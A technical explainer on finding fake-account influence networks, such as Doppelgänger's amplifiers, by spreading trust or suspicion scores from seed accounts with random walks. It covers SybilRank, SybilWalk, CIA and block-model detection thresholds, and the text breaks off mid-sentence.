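# Finding AI-run influence networks by random walks from known bad accounts, using links and behaviour

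## Background: accounts as a graph and scores that spread from seeds

Seed-based detection finds hidden members of a network of fake accounts on a social platform when an investigator already knows a few of them. The investigator treats the platform as a graph, with accounts as points and their interactions as lines, then assigns a score to the known accounts and lets it spread along the lines. Accounts that collect a lot of score become suspects. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 2000s for peer-to-peer networks and later applied it to social media. Some newer variants also take behaviour into account by passing more of the score between accounts that act alike.

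*One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a study of the Russian operation Doppelgänger by the security vendor Alethea, describes a case from October 2026 in which more than 50 fake personas on X posted in synchronised bursts and more than 1,000 other accounts quoted those posts into unrelated conversations. An analyst who has confirmed three or four of these accounts has to find the other thousand among everyone else on the platform. Reading profiles one at a time does not help much, because nearly all the amplifying accounts had bare default profiles, as many real people do, and each posted about once every 14 minutes, a pace that a very heavy user could match. Comparing the accounts exposed them, because they quoted the same posts on a shared schedule and every amplifier that Alethea sampled was created within the same eight and a half hours on October 5.

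### Fake accounts, operations and seeds

A Sybil account is one of many fake accounts run by a single operator. The name comes from a book about a patient with sixteen personalities, and Yu, in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011), traces its use in computing to a 2002 paper by Douceur on networks where one participant poses as many. An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to sway opinion through accounts that hide who runs them. Meta's policy *Inauthentic Behavior* defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate "in which fake accounts are central to the operation", and the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, defines the term similarly. Neither definition depends on whether the posts are false. That suits graph methods, which do not check whether posts are true, but for the same reason a graph method alone cannot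 distinguish an influence operation from a business that sells likes.

Behavioural attributes are measured facts about an account, such as posting times, wording, account age and reply habits. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025), a survey of the field, adds some that only the platform can see, including the account's IP address and the share of its friend requests that other users accept. Some attributes are much easier to forge than others. Generative AI has made a plausible face, biography and comment history easy to produce, and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) finds some generative AI in every influence network it covers. Meta's investigators say that behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis still work, because operators find them hard to mask entirely. They may be right, but their evidence comes only from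 networks that Meta caught, so it would not include a network that did mask these signals.

A seed is an account that the investigator already knows to be genuine or fake, and from which a score spreads. A trust score spreads from genuine accounts, and the suspects are the accounts that receive little of it. A suspicion score spreads from known fakes, and the suspects are those that receive a lot. The target cluster is the hidden group that the investigator hopes to recover. It has k members in a graph of n accounts, and k is usually tiny compared with n.

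### Which links can carry a score

In an interaction graph, each node is an account, and an edge joins two accounts when one follows, befriends, replies to or reposts the other. Friendships are mutual, but follows, replies and reposts have a direction, and one account can create them alone.

This difference affects how strong the evidence from an edge is. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan argue for using graphs because a fake account can send a friend request to anyone, but the recipient decides whether to accept it, so the fake has little or no control over its position among genuine users. That seems right for friendships, at least if people are choosy, but it is much too strong for one-sided links. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement on seven platforms in autumn 2025 to test the platforms' defences. For €252 they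 received 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, as well as views, from about 30,000 fake accounts. The accounts themselves sold for 1.3 euro cents on X and 8.6 on Facebook. At such prices an operator can have as many outgoing links as the platform allows. Links from genuine users who follow back, answer or accept a request are much scarcer.

An attack edge joins a fake account to a genuine one, and g is the number of attack edges. Yu shows why early designs could treat g as small. An edge in those designs meant real trust between two people who had confirmed it outside the system, so g depended on how many people the operator had actually befriended, and creating more fake identities did not increase it. Social platforms rarely record such strict ties. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe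 SybilRank, a trust-spreading system that approximates these ties by using only two-way friendships. They suggest that a platform might narrow these further to close ties.

The Doppelgänger accounts show how a careless choice of links can go wrong. Each amplifier quoted a fake persona's post and posted the quotation as a reply to a popular post by a politician, a news outlet or a sports account. A graph of quotations would connect the fakes tightly to one another, since they all quoted the same few dozen accounts. If the investigator adds replies to the same graph, each reply also creates an attack edge, and a lot of suspicion spreads to the politicians and sports accounts simply because their posts were popular.

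All these methods rely on homophily, the tendency of linked accounts to be of the same kind, genuine or fake. One simple measure is the share of edges that join two accounts of the same kind. When operators keep their accounts from linking to one another, the fake accounts lose this homophily, and investigators often turn to a similarity network, where an edge joins accounts that act alike, whether or not they ever interact. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains that operators plan their coordination to be covert, so follows and friendships may not reveal it. To build such a network, analysts start with a table of accounts against the things they acted on (a web address, a hashtag, a post) and join accounts whose rows match more closely than expected by chance. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that analysts often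 give less weight to actions that are common across the platform, because thousands of unconnected people share a big news story on the same day.

### A walk on eight accounts

Scores usually spread by a random walk. A walker stands on an account, picks one of its links at random, crosses it, and repeats. Nobody needs to simulate the walker, because the chance of finding it on each account follows from simple bookkeeping. Each account divides its current score equally among its neighbours, then adds up what its neighbours have sent to it:

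new score of v = sum, over the neighbours u of v, of (old score of u ÷ number of links of u)

The total never changes. The number of links an account has is its degree.

Suppose a network has eight accounts. The fakes a, b, c and d all link to one another, and so do the real users u, v, w and x. One more link, called an attack edge, joins d to u. Homophily is high because 12 of the 13 links join accounts of the same kind. The investigator knows only that a is fake, and assigns it one unit of suspicion.

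On the first step, a sends a third of the unit to each of b, c and d. On the second step, b and c each send 1/9 to each of their three neighbours, and d sends 1/12 to each of its four neighbours, a, b, c and u. So a receives 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/12 = 11/36, and we calculate the other accounts' totals the same way.

| Account | Links | After one step | After two steps | Two-step score ÷ links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
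| a (seed) | 3 | 0 | 11/36 | 0.102 |
| b | 3 | 1/3 | 7/36 | 0.065 |
| c | 3 | 1/3 | 7/36 | 0.065 |
| d | 4 | 1/3 | 8/36 | 0.056 |
| u | 4 | 0 | 3/36 | 0.021 |
| v, w, x | 3 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two steps the fakes hold 33/36 of the suspicion. The innocent account u holds the other 3/36 only because it is linked to d. Perhaps u accepted a friend request without thinking.

The last column divides each score by the account's degree. Without that correction, d ranks above b and c only because it has an extra link. The distortion would be far worse on a real platform, where a celebrity with a million links collects some score from nearly everywhere. Dividing by degree also makes sense because a walk that runs long enough on a connected graph like this one gives each account a score exactly proportional to its degree, wherever the walk began. Every account in the example would then have a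 score of 1/26 (about 0.038) per link, and each group would hold half the total score. After two steps, all four fakes are above 1/26 per link and all four real users are below it.

Stopping the walk early is useful because score keeps leaking out of the fake group. After three steps the fakes have about 88% of the score, down from 92%, and the leak continues until the ranking carries no information. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walker's position barely depends on where it started. An investigator wants to stop before the mixing time of the whole graph, but after the score has reached all of the seed's own group. Cao and colleagues illustrate the same effect with trust spreading from two genuine seeds on a graph of nine accounts. After four steps, every genuine account had more trust per link than any fake, but after more than fifty the difference had gone.

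The score leaks more slowly from a group that is better separated from the rest of the graph, and conductance measures this separation. A group's conductance is the share of its link-ends that belong to links leaving the group. (If the group has more than half of all link-ends, the share is taken of the other side's link-ends instead.) The fakes have 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13 link-ends and one link that leaves, so their conductance is 1/13. The real users' conductance is also 1/13, since they have 13 link-ends and the same single link. A group with low conductance always makes the mixing time of the whole graph long, as Yu points out, though a long mixing time need not come from such a group.

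The two groups come out equal because the eight-account graph is symmetrical, so no calculation on the links alone could show which half is fake. Yu makes the same point about Sybil defences in general, noting that a clear cut between two regions may still not show which one is honest. The seed determines which half is marked as fake. If the investigator had mistaken u for a fake, the same arithmetic would have marked the real users as fake.

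*Using PageRank to Locally Partition a Graph* (Andersen, Chung and Lang, 2006) describes a sweep that can turn the ranking into a list of suspects. The sweep adds accounts to a group one by one, in order of score per link, and keeps the group with the lowest conductance. In the example, the seed alone has conductance 1, since all its links leave. Adding b lowers this to 2/3, c to 1/3 and d to 1/13, but adding u raises it to 1/3. The sweep therefore keeps a, b, c and d, which is the right answer, and leaves out u despite the suspicion on it.

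Andersen and colleagues replace early stopping with restarts. At each step the walker jumps back to the seed with a fixed probability α, and otherwise moves as before. The final scores are a weighted average over walks of every length. The weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each step, so short walks count most. (Their version also lets the walker stay put half the time, which only changes what a given α means.) With α = 1/5 and the ordinary walk, the scores in the example settle at 0.330 for a, 0.172 for b and for c, 0.192 for d, 0.058 for u and 0.025 for each of v, w and x. The scores never even out, however long the process runs. Computing a good approximation involves only accounts near the seed, so the amount of work does not grow with the size of the platform.

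Whether a walk should restart depends on whether it spreads trust or suspicion. SybilRank spreads trust, and its walks do not restart because Cao and colleagues found that jumping back to the genuine seeds would give high trust to any fake account that had got close to one. When spreading suspicion, favouring accounts near the seed is mostly useful, since the accounts sought are probably there. However, each restart also sends more suspicion to the genuine neighbours of a known fake, such as u.

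### Measuring success when the target is rare

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are truly bad. Recall is the share of bad accounts that the method flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. If the investigator skips the sweep and flags every account with any suspicion after two steps, the flagged accounts are b, c, d and u, leaving out the seed because its status was already known. Recall is then 1, precision is 3/4 and F1 is 6/7.

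Half the accounts in the example are fake, which makes precision look much better than it would be where fakes are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of them in the target cluster, and a behaviour classifier catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 fakes and 9,990 genuine users, so its precision is only 9%. Genuine users outnumber fakes by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct hits. Reports from the public have much the same problem. The Spanish network Tuenti received about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts a day, and Cao and colleagues record that only about 5% of the suspected accounts proved to be fake. Because people react angrily when a platform suspends them by mistake, SybilRank gives human inspectors a ranked list of accounts and leaves the decision to them.

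Links can help by raising the share of fakes among the accounts the classifier checks. Suppose a walk from a few bad seeds narrows the million accounts to 5,000, of which 800 belong to the cluster. On those 5,000, the same classifier flags 792 fakes and 42 genuine users. Precision rises to 95%, recall falls to 79% because the walk missed 200 fakes, and F1 rises from 0.17 to 0.86. These figures are invented, and they depend on the classifier's errors being unrelated to the links. The gain could be much smaller if the genuine users near the seeds also behave like the fakes, as political enthusiasts might if they repost the same things at the same hours.

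They also assume that the operator does not adapt. If a, b, c and d each had one link to a different real user, the group's conductance would rise from 1/13 to 1/4. If they then dropped their links to one another, it would rise to 1, and the whole unit of suspicion would pass from a to an innocent user on the first step. This would limit the operator, because accounts that never interact cannot openly amplify one another, though they might still post at the same times. Evidence is therefore needed on whether links and behaviour together can reveal a coordinated group when neither is enough alone, and on how well the method still works once the operator changes whom the accounts connect to and how they act.

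## Theory: what is proved about spreading trust and suspicion

Methods that spread scores over a graph began in peer-to-peer networks, where no platform vouches for newcomers and each participant must decide alone whom to accept. *SybilGuard* (2006), by Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, proposed that participants use the graph of real-world trust between them. In that graph, attack edges (links between fake and genuine accounts) are scarce however many fakes the operator creates, so a walk from a genuine account seldom crosses one.

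In SybilGuard, each account fixes in advance which link a walk will leave by, depending on the link it arrived by. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path afterwards. A participant accepts a newcomer only if their walks meet. Walks from the fakes behind one attack edge all merge as they cross it, so the length of the walk limits how many fakes can get in through that edge. The walks must be long, of the order of √n log n steps, or genuine participants' walks would not meet either. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, puts the result at nearly 2,000 accepted fakes per attack edge in a graph of a million accounts.

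SybilLimit, an improved design by Yu and colleagues, replaces the long walk with many walks of about log n steps and compares only the last link of each. This reduces the number of accepted fakes to about 10 per attack edge. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues explain why short walks are enough in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*. If two participants each draw about √m links at random from the m links among genuine accounts, the chance that they share at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and slightly larger samples make it almost certain. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on mixing time can get below the order of one accepted fake per attack edge, because a fake whose only link goes to a real user has the same place in the graph as a real newcomer with one friend.

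### Spreading trust: SybilRank

A platform can see the whole graph, so it can compute where walks end up without simulating them. SybilRank, Cao and colleagues' trust-spreading system, starts by dividing a total amount of trust equally among the accounts that staff have checked and found genuine. It then repeats the update used on the eight-account graph, in which each account splits its trust equally among its friends and its new trust is the sum of what it receives from them.

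After about log n rounds, the algorithm stops, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts, with the suspects at the bottom. Using many seeds limits the damage from choosing a fake account as a seed, because one fake among 100 seeds starts with only 1% of the trust. The seeds should also be spread over the platform's communities, or genuine users far from any seed would receive too little trust and look fake.

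SybilRank stops early because trust per friend would otherwise even out over the whole platform, as it does on the eight-account graph. Restarts would avoid this, but Cao and colleagues reject both common kinds. In PageRank, which Google's founders proposed for ranking web pages, the walker sometimes jumps to a random node. These jumps would give fakes trust in every round, even without attack edges. Jumps back to the seeds favour fakes that are close to a seed. Both kinds also make the process settle quickly, so stopping after log n rounds would change little. An older method with restarts needed only 10 rounds to settle on a graph of 1,000 accounts.

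Cao and colleagues prove that the number of fakes ranked above genuine accounts is at most a constant times g log n, where g is the number of attack edges. The theorem assumes that the attack edges land on genuine accounts at random and that the genuine part of the graph is "fast mixing", with a mixing time of order log n steps.

The proof limits how much trust can reach fake accounts. All trust starts among genuine accounts and can leave only over attack edges. Since the genuine region mixes fast, its accounts soon hold about the same trust per link, which we can call one unit. An attack edge carries about one unit across in each round, and SybilRank stops after about log n rounds, so about log n units cross each attack edge. In the early rounds most trust sits near the seeds, but an attack edge placed at random still carries one unit on average. A fake must hold one unit for each of its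 links to rank level with a genuine account. The trust from one attack edge can therefore raise only about log n fakes to that level, however the operator links them together.

On a platform with 10 million accounts, log n is about 16, so the limit is on the order of 16 fakes per attack edge. If an operator mass-produces 100,000 fakes and persuades real users to accept 100 friend requests, about 1,600 fakes can hide among the genuine accounts, and the other 98,400 rank below them. The theorem gives a strong guarantee against this sort of cheap, large-scale attack, which is the kind Cao and colleagues had in mind.

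This guarantee does not help against a small operation that takes some care. If 1,000 fakes, roughly the size of the Doppelgänger amplifier network, each have 19 links to other fakes and one to a real user, there are 1,000 attack edges. Up to 16,000 fakes could then hide, and the operation has only 1,000. About 63 accepted requests across the whole network would be enough to make the limit meaningless. Better mathematics would not change this much, because the lower bound of Yu and colleagues means that no guarantee of this type can cover an operation in which every account wins one real contact.

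The ranking can still be useful. In this example, one in 20 of the fakes' links leads to a genuine account, so each round closes 5% of the remaining gap between the fakes' trust per link and the genuine level. After 16 rounds the fakes reach 1 − 0.95^16, or 56% of that level. If all genuine accounts held equal trust per link, every fake would rank below them, but a newcomer or a user in a remote community could easily hold less than 56% too. If five of each fake's 20 links led to genuine accounts, the fakes would reach 99%, and the ranking would no longer separate the two groups.

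The claim that genuine users hold nearly equal trust depends on the fast-mixing assumption, for which the evidence is mixed. Yu and colleagues measured three large networks, including the friendship site Friendster and the blogging site LiveJournal, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Alvisi and colleagues object that such protocols first remove every account with fewer than five links, which discards more than 85% of the accounts in a network of Wikipedia editors' discussions. Cao and colleagues reply, in effect, that SybilRank in practice needs only a genuine region that mixes faster than the whole graph. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but the theorem still needs the stronger assumption.

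### Using both kinds of label: SybilWalk

SybilRank does not use known fakes. SybilWalk, introduced by Jia, Wang and Gong in *Random Walk based Fake Account Detection in Online Social Networks*, uses both known genuine and known fake accounts. It adds two label nodes to the graph, one for "genuine" and one for "fake", and links each known account to its label. An account's badness score is the probability that a random walk starting there reaches the fake label before the genuine one.

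SybilWalk doesn't need to simulate these walks either. The walker's first step takes it to a random neighbour, so an account's score equals the average of its neighbours' scores. SybilWalk gives the fake label a score of 1, the genuine label 0 and every account 0.5, then repeatedly replaces each account's score with that average until the scores stop changing.

In the eight-account graph, a to d are fake and u to x are real users. Suppose the investigator has labelled a as fake and x as genuine. The scores settle at 0.75 for a, 0.69 for b and c, 0.63 for d, 0.38 for u, 0.31 for v and w, and 0.25 for x, so a cut-off at 0.5 correctly separates the fakes from the real users. Account a reaches only 0.75 despite its label because its score also depends on its neighbours. This is useful when a label is wrong, since the neighbours' scores can outweigh it.

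Jia and colleagues prove that at most O(g log n ÷ d) fakes score lower than some genuine accounts, where d is the average number of links per fake. They make the same assumptions as SybilRank about mixing and random attack edges. Fakes start with a higher average score than genuine accounts, and the two averages can move towards each other only through attack edges. When fakes have more links among themselves, attack edges make up a smaller share of their links, so their average falls more slowly.

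Dividing by d is a large improvement when the fakes are densely linked. The proof gives an explicit limit of 2 × g × (number of rounds) ÷ d. For the 1,000 fakes above, this is 2 × 1,000 × 16 ÷ 20 = 1,600, which is ten times smaller than 16,000 but still more than the number of fakes. Much of the gain may come from more careful counting. SybilRank ranks by trust per link, so a fake with 20 links needs 20 units of trust to pass as genuine. If every fake had at least d links, the border argument for SybilRank would seem to allow the same division.

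The proof is also looser than the theorem's statement suggests. Its equations describe only the averages, treat the fakes as if they all had about d links, and leave out what the label nodes add in each round. An operator could keep d high with a densely linked core of fakes and give other fakes a single link each, to a real user. Each of those other fakes would take on the score of the user it links to.

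### Spreading suspicion: CIA

Spreading suspicion from known bad accounts and using behaviour to steer it goes back at least to 2012, when Yang, Harkreader and colleagues described the Criminal account Inference Algorithm (CIA) in *Analyzing Spammer's Social Networks for Fun and Profit*. They studied Twitter accounts that posted links to malware and scams. The algorithm relies on the observation that such accounts tend to follow one another and write about the same things.

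CIA passes suspicion from an account to its followers. The direction makes sense because a spammer can follow anybody, whereas ordinary users rarely choose to follow a spammer. Each known bad account starts with a score, everyone else starts with zero, and the algorithm repeats this update until the scores settle:

new score of i = 0.85 × sum, over the accounts j that i follows, of (weight of i for j × old score of j) + 0.15 × starting score of i

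The weight depends on wording. For each account CIA picks out representative terms, roughly the words that are frequent in that account's posts and rare in other people's, and it computes a similarity between every account and each of its followers. Then

weight of i for j = similarity of i and j ÷ sum of the similarities between j and all its followers

Suppose a known spammer has three followers, with similarities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The first receives 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 of the spammer's score and the others receive 0.0425 each. If all three were equally similar, each would receive 0.283. Dividing the score among followers accounts for social closeness. An account with 10,000 followers passes very little to any one of them, on the idea that a tie to a very popular account means less.

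The formula's weights from any account always add up to 1, so only relative similarity matters. Behaviour changes how suspicion is divided among an account's followers but doesn't reduce the total passed on. If a known spammer has two followers, both real people whose posts look nothing like spam, with similarities of 0.02 and 0.01, they still receive two thirds and one third of what the spammer passes on. This weakness is relevant to steering by behaviour in general.

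Some real users are also much more exposed than others. Yang and colleagues used blank accounts to follow 500 ordinary users and 500 users who had very many followers and followed very many people. Within 48 hours, 1.8% of the ordinary users had followed back, against 47.8% of the highly connected ones. People who follow everyone back collect suspicion from every spammer who follows them, and CIA, unlike SybilRank, does not divide the final score by the number of links.

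The restart probability in these formulas is 0.15, but Jia and colleagues give the reverse, 0.85, when they describe how they ran CIA in their comparison. Walks of two or more steps contribute 72% of the score at 0.15, compared with only about 2% at 0.85. If the experiments followed that description, scores hardly spread beyond the seeds' own followers, and CIA's poor results there are weaker evidence against it.

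Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation*, show that all these methods have the same form. In each round every account combines what its neighbours pass to it with some prior knowledge about the account itself. SybilRank is the case with a restart probability of zero and a final division by degree, and in CIA the prior knowledge is the list of known fakes. Their own method, SybilSCAR, measures every score as a distance from 0.5, where 0.5 means "no idea", and uses the rule

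score of u = prior of u + 2 × sum, over the neighbours v of u, of (score of v × strength of the link)

The strength is positive if linked accounts tend to be of the same kind and negative if they tend to differ. Wang and colleagues note that the prior can come from a behaviour classifier. Behaviour can therefore be used either to weight the links, as in CIA, or to set each account's prior. Using it in the prior avoids the weakness described above, because a real user who behaves nothing like a spammer starts below 0.5, which can offset some of the suspicion that reaches them.

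| Method | Seeds | Restart | Proved limit on fakes that pass as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | one genuine account | no | O(g √n log n), for g well below √n ÷ log n |
| SybilLimit | one genuine account | no | O(g log n), for g well below n ÷ log n |
| SybilRank | genuine accounts | no | O(g log n) |
| SybilWalk | genuine and fake accounts | no | O(g log n ÷ d) |
| SybilSCAR | genuine and fake accounts | prior added in every round | O(g log n ÷ d), proved only for a simpler version that uses the priors once, at the start |
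| CIA | fake accounts | probability 0.15 | none known |

### Why suspicion is not trust in reverse

Swapping "genuine" and "fake" in SybilRank's bound does not give a bound for CIA, because the two regions differ so much in size. If each of the 10 million accounts has 20 links and the 1,000 fakes still have one real contact each, the genuine region has about 200 million link-ends and 1,000 attack edges, so trust loses 0.0005% of its total per round. Suspicion starts in a region with 20,000 link-ends and the same 1,000 attack edges, so it loses 5% per round, and after the 16 rounds that suit SybilRank, 56% of it is outside the cluster. Suspicion only has to fill the cluster, which might take about seven rounds, since log 1,000 is about 7, but even then 30% would have leaked out.

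The bounds in the table limit how many fakes pass as genuine, but an investigator who spreads suspicion also needs to know how many genuine users will come under suspicion. Jia and colleagues leave a bound on that number to future work. The investigator also can't assume that the fakes form one connected, fast-mixing region. Of the 2,060 spam accounts in the sample that Yang and colleagues analysed, 521 had no follow link to any other account in the sample. Suspicion from another spammer in the sample could reach these accounts only through accounts outside it. The data covered only part of Twitter, so the true share of isolated accounts is probably lower.

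Spreading suspicion is therefore better understood as a local search. The investigator looks near a known fake account for a group with low conductance, meaning one whose links mostly stay inside it, and the rest of the platform hardly matters. The main tool is personalised PageRank, a random walk that restarts at the known fake, and Andersen and colleagues have proved its basic guarantees.

Their algorithm gives each account a settled score and a residue, and the seed starts with a residue of 1. The algorithm picks any account whose residue is at least ε times its number of links. It moves a fraction α of that residue into the settled score, leaves half of the remainder where it is, and divides the other half equally among the account's neighbours. It repeats this until no account has a large enough residue. Each step at an account with d links settles at least αεd, and there is only one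 unit to settle, so the algorithm handles at most 1/(αε) links in total. With α = 0.1, and ε = 1/200,000 to suit a cluster with 20,000 link-ends, the limit is 2 million links, compared with 3.2 billion for 16 rounds over the whole platform.

If the cluster has conductance Φ and the search starts from a suitable member, at least 1 − Φ/α of the score stays inside the cluster. Suitable members hold at least half of the cluster's link-ends. If α is also at least 10Φ and the cluster has no more than two thirds of all link-ends, a sweep through the ranking finds a group whose conductance is at most √(90 α log(30√V)), where V is the cluster's number of link-ends. With α set to 10Φ, this bound is O(√(Φ log V)), so a well-separated cluster leads to a well-separated group.

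For the 1,000 fakes Φ is 5%, so α has to be 0.5. The first part then keeps at least 90% of the score inside the cluster, but mainly because a walk that restarts half the time hardly leaves the seed. The second part gives a limit of about 19, which is useless because conductance cannot exceed 1. The limit falls below 1 only if the whole cluster has at most two links to the outside. These are worst-case constants, and actual searches do far better. On the eight-account graph, the sweep found the fakes exactly, although their conductance was 1/13. Still, the theorem guarantees an investigator very little for a cluster of realistic size.

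In the later paper *A Local Graph Partitioning Algorithm Using Heat Kernel Pagerank*, Chung changes how the weights of longer walks fall off and removes the factor √(log V), which is about three for this cluster. She proves this only for seeds that make up at least a quarter of the group. The original theorem also assumes links without direction, whereas follows and reposts have one. Andersen, Chung and Lang (2008), in *Local Partitioning for Directed Graphs Using PageRank*, prove a guarantee of the same form for directed graphs, defining conductance by how often a long walk would cross each link.

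None of this shows that the group found is an influence operation. A football club's supporters or a large family can also have low conductance, and a bad seed with friends in such a group could lead the sweep to it. A refined version of the algorithm by Andersen and colleagues guarantees a minimum overlap with the cluster, but it sets no useful limit on how many outsiders the result includes.

### Ranking outwards from a known account

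Alvisi and colleagues extend the local view into a general argument about what Sybil defence should aim to do. They first ask which features of a social network are hardest for an attacker to imitate. An attacker who builds a fake copy of a network can match its distribution of friend counts without any attack edges, and its diameter (the longest distance between two accounts) with one. Conductance is much harder to match. For a Facebook sample with about 63,000 accounts and 817,000 links, their formula gives roughly 64,000 attack edges, about one for every genuine account.

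Conductance is the right thing to measure, but Alvisi and colleagues think the early methods were wrong to use it to classify every account on the platform. Real networks consist of tight communities, and two genuine communities can have as few links between them as genuine accounts have with fakes. A method that tries to classify every account will then mistake members of a distant genuine community for fakes. Alvisi and colleagues recommend instead starting from one account known to be honest, ranking the others by their personalised PageRank score from that account divided by their number of links, and accepting as many from the top of the list as the application needs.

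They disagree with Cao and colleagues about restarts, mostly because their aims differ. SybilRank has to spread trust to every genuine user, and restarts would keep too much of it near the seeds. A ranking that covers only the seed's own community can use restarts, provided they are rare enough for the walk to cover that community before restarting.

Their theorem applies to any connected group C with mixing time τ and V link-ends, provided the number of links leaving C is small compared with V/τ. If the restart probability is 1/(10τ), then for nearly every seed in C, the accounts whose score per link is above a fixed threshold include almost all of C and very little else, counted in link-ends. The proof combines two facts. Walks rarely leave C, because they last about 10τ steps on average and each step leaves with a probability of about (links leaving C)/V. And about 90% of walks last longer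 than τ steps, by which time they have spread evenly over C.

Alvisi and colleagues had honest communities in mind, but their theorem doesn't require the members to be honest. If C is a covert network and the seed is one of its accounts, the theorem gives conditions under which spreading suspicion from the seed recovers the whole network. It also identifies the group's members, whereas the guarantee of Andersen and colleagues only limits the conductance of whatever the sweep finds. The conditions are demanding, though. If a random walk among the 1,000 fakes mixes in seven steps, the proof limits the share of suspicion that leaks out to roughly 10 × 7 × (attack edges)/20,000. With 29 attack edges that is about 10%. With 1,000 it is 350%, so the bound is uninformative. Alvisi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and when they simulated isolated fakes with many real contacts each, no method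 they tried, including their own, beat a random ranking.

They consider using several seeds, as SybilRank does, effective in practice and promising for research, but note that strong guarantees do not follow immediately. Even a well-separated group has a few members at its border, and walks from those members can put most of their score into one small area on the other side. A known fake with unusually many real friends is therefore a bad seed for spreading suspicion, because it could push a handful of innocent users to the top of the list.

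These results suggest that weighting by behaviour should help, though nobody has proved a bound for CIA. They are all limited by the share of score that leaves the cluster at each step, which weights change. Suppose each of the 1,000 fakes has 20 followers, of whom 19 are fakes with a similarity of 0.9 and one is a real user with a similarity of 0.1. Without weights, 5% of the score leaves at each step. With CIA's weights, the share is 0.1 ÷ (19 × 0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.6%. If the argument of Alvisi and colleagues carries over to weighted links, its cap on leaked suspicion falls from a meaningless 350% to about 41%. The gain depends entirely on the real follower writing differently from the fakes. A sincere supporter of the same cause who uses the same words would have a similarity close to 0.9, and the share would return to about 5%.

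## Theory: when links and attributes together reveal a group

The bounds on spreading trust or suspicion apply to particular algorithms, and they become uninformative once a covert network has many links to real users. Another method might still find that network in the same data. To learn how much any method could achieve, statisticians study an invented platform. They choose a hidden grouping of the accounts, randomly generate links and attributes that depend on it, and work out how strong that dependence must be for the grouping to be recoverable from the links and attributes alone. The answers are often exact for the invented platform, but how well they apply to a real one depends on how closely the two match.

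### Two equal groups

The usual model that combines links with attributes is the contextual stochastic block model. Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, split n accounts at random into two groups of about equal size. Two accounts in the same group link with probability (d + λ√d)/n, and two accounts in different groups with probability (d − λ√d)/n. Here d is the average number of links per account, and λ measures how strongly accounts favour their own side. Each account also has a long list of attributes, which consists of a weak group signal and random noise:

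attributes of account i = ± √(μ/n) × u + noise

The sign is plus for one group and minus for the other. The vector u is the combination of attributes on which the groups differ. It is the same for every account and unknown to the investigator. The signal strength is μ, and ρ is the number of accounts divided by the number of attributes (gamma in the paper). Links and attributes are independent apart from the shared grouping.

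Links alone reveal something about the groups only if λ² is above 1. An account expects (d + λ√d)/2 links to its own side and (d − λ√d)/2 to the other, so λ² is the square of the difference between these numbers divided by their total. Attributes alone need μ²/ρ above 1. Deshpande and colleagues found that the two quantities simply add up. With both sources, an investigator can do better than chance if

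λ² + μ²/ρ > 1

and no method can if the sum is below 1, however much computing power it uses.

Suppose each account has 20 links on average, λ² is 0.6 and μ²/ρ is 0.5. An account then has about 11.7 links to its own side and 8.3 to the other. Neither links nor attributes alone would reveal the group, and links alone would need a split of about 12.2 to 7.8. Together they are enough, because λ² and μ²/ρ add up to 1.1.

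Deshpande and colleagues derived this threshold with a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics and proved it only for graphs with very many links per account. Lu and Sen (2020), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Model*, proved it whenever accounts average more than one link. They also showed that the same threshold determines whether anyone can reliably tell such a platform from one without groups.

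Their proof explains why the two sources add up. Lu and Sen count chains of accounts in which each step either follows a link or goes from one account to another through an attribute, much as an edge in a similarity network would. For closed chains of t steps, l of them through attributes, their formulas make the squared ratio of signal to noise proportional to

(number of ways to place l attribute steps among t) × (λ²)^(t−l) × (μ²/ρ)^l

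By the binomial theorem, summing this over every l gives (λ² + μ²/ρ)^t, and dividing by 2t gives the total strength. In the example, chains of links alone weaken as 0.6^t and chains of attributes alone as 0.5^t, but the total including mixed chains grows as 1.1^t. Lu and Sen's method for recovering the groups uses chains that mix link and attribute steps in the ratio λ² to μ²/ρ, here six to five.

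The growth is slow just above the threshold. The ratio 1.1^t/(2t) exceeds 1 only after nearly 50 steps, whereas Lu and Sen's limits cover chains much shorter than √(log n), which is 3.7 for a million accounts. The theorem therefore guarantees little about the example on a platform of realistic size. In simulations, however, Deshpande and colleagues found that a practical algorithm succeeds down to the predicted line on data from the model. The algorithm is related to the random walk. In each round, it updates an account's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores and adds a term for how well the account's attributes match the current guess at u. Like SybilSCAR, it adds behaviour to the score, whereas CIA uses behaviour to weight the links.

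The threshold for attributes is also strict because the investigator does not know which attributes matter. With ten accounts per attribute in the example, μ is about 2.2, and somebody who knew u could label 68% of accounts correctly from their attributes alone. An investigator with a behaviour classifier trained on earlier operations is in roughly that position and can already do better than chance. The model describes the harder case of an operation whose habits are new.

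Real platforms record several kinds of link, such as follows and reposts. *Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models* (2026) extends the threshold to this case and proves that efficient algorithms reach it. If every kind of link reflects the same grouping, each one adds its own λ² to the total, so attributes worth 0.5, follows worth 0.3 and reposts worth 0.3 are enough together. The groupings may differ a little, however, for example because some fake accounts only repost. If c is the correlation between one layer's grouping and the common one, the layer contributes

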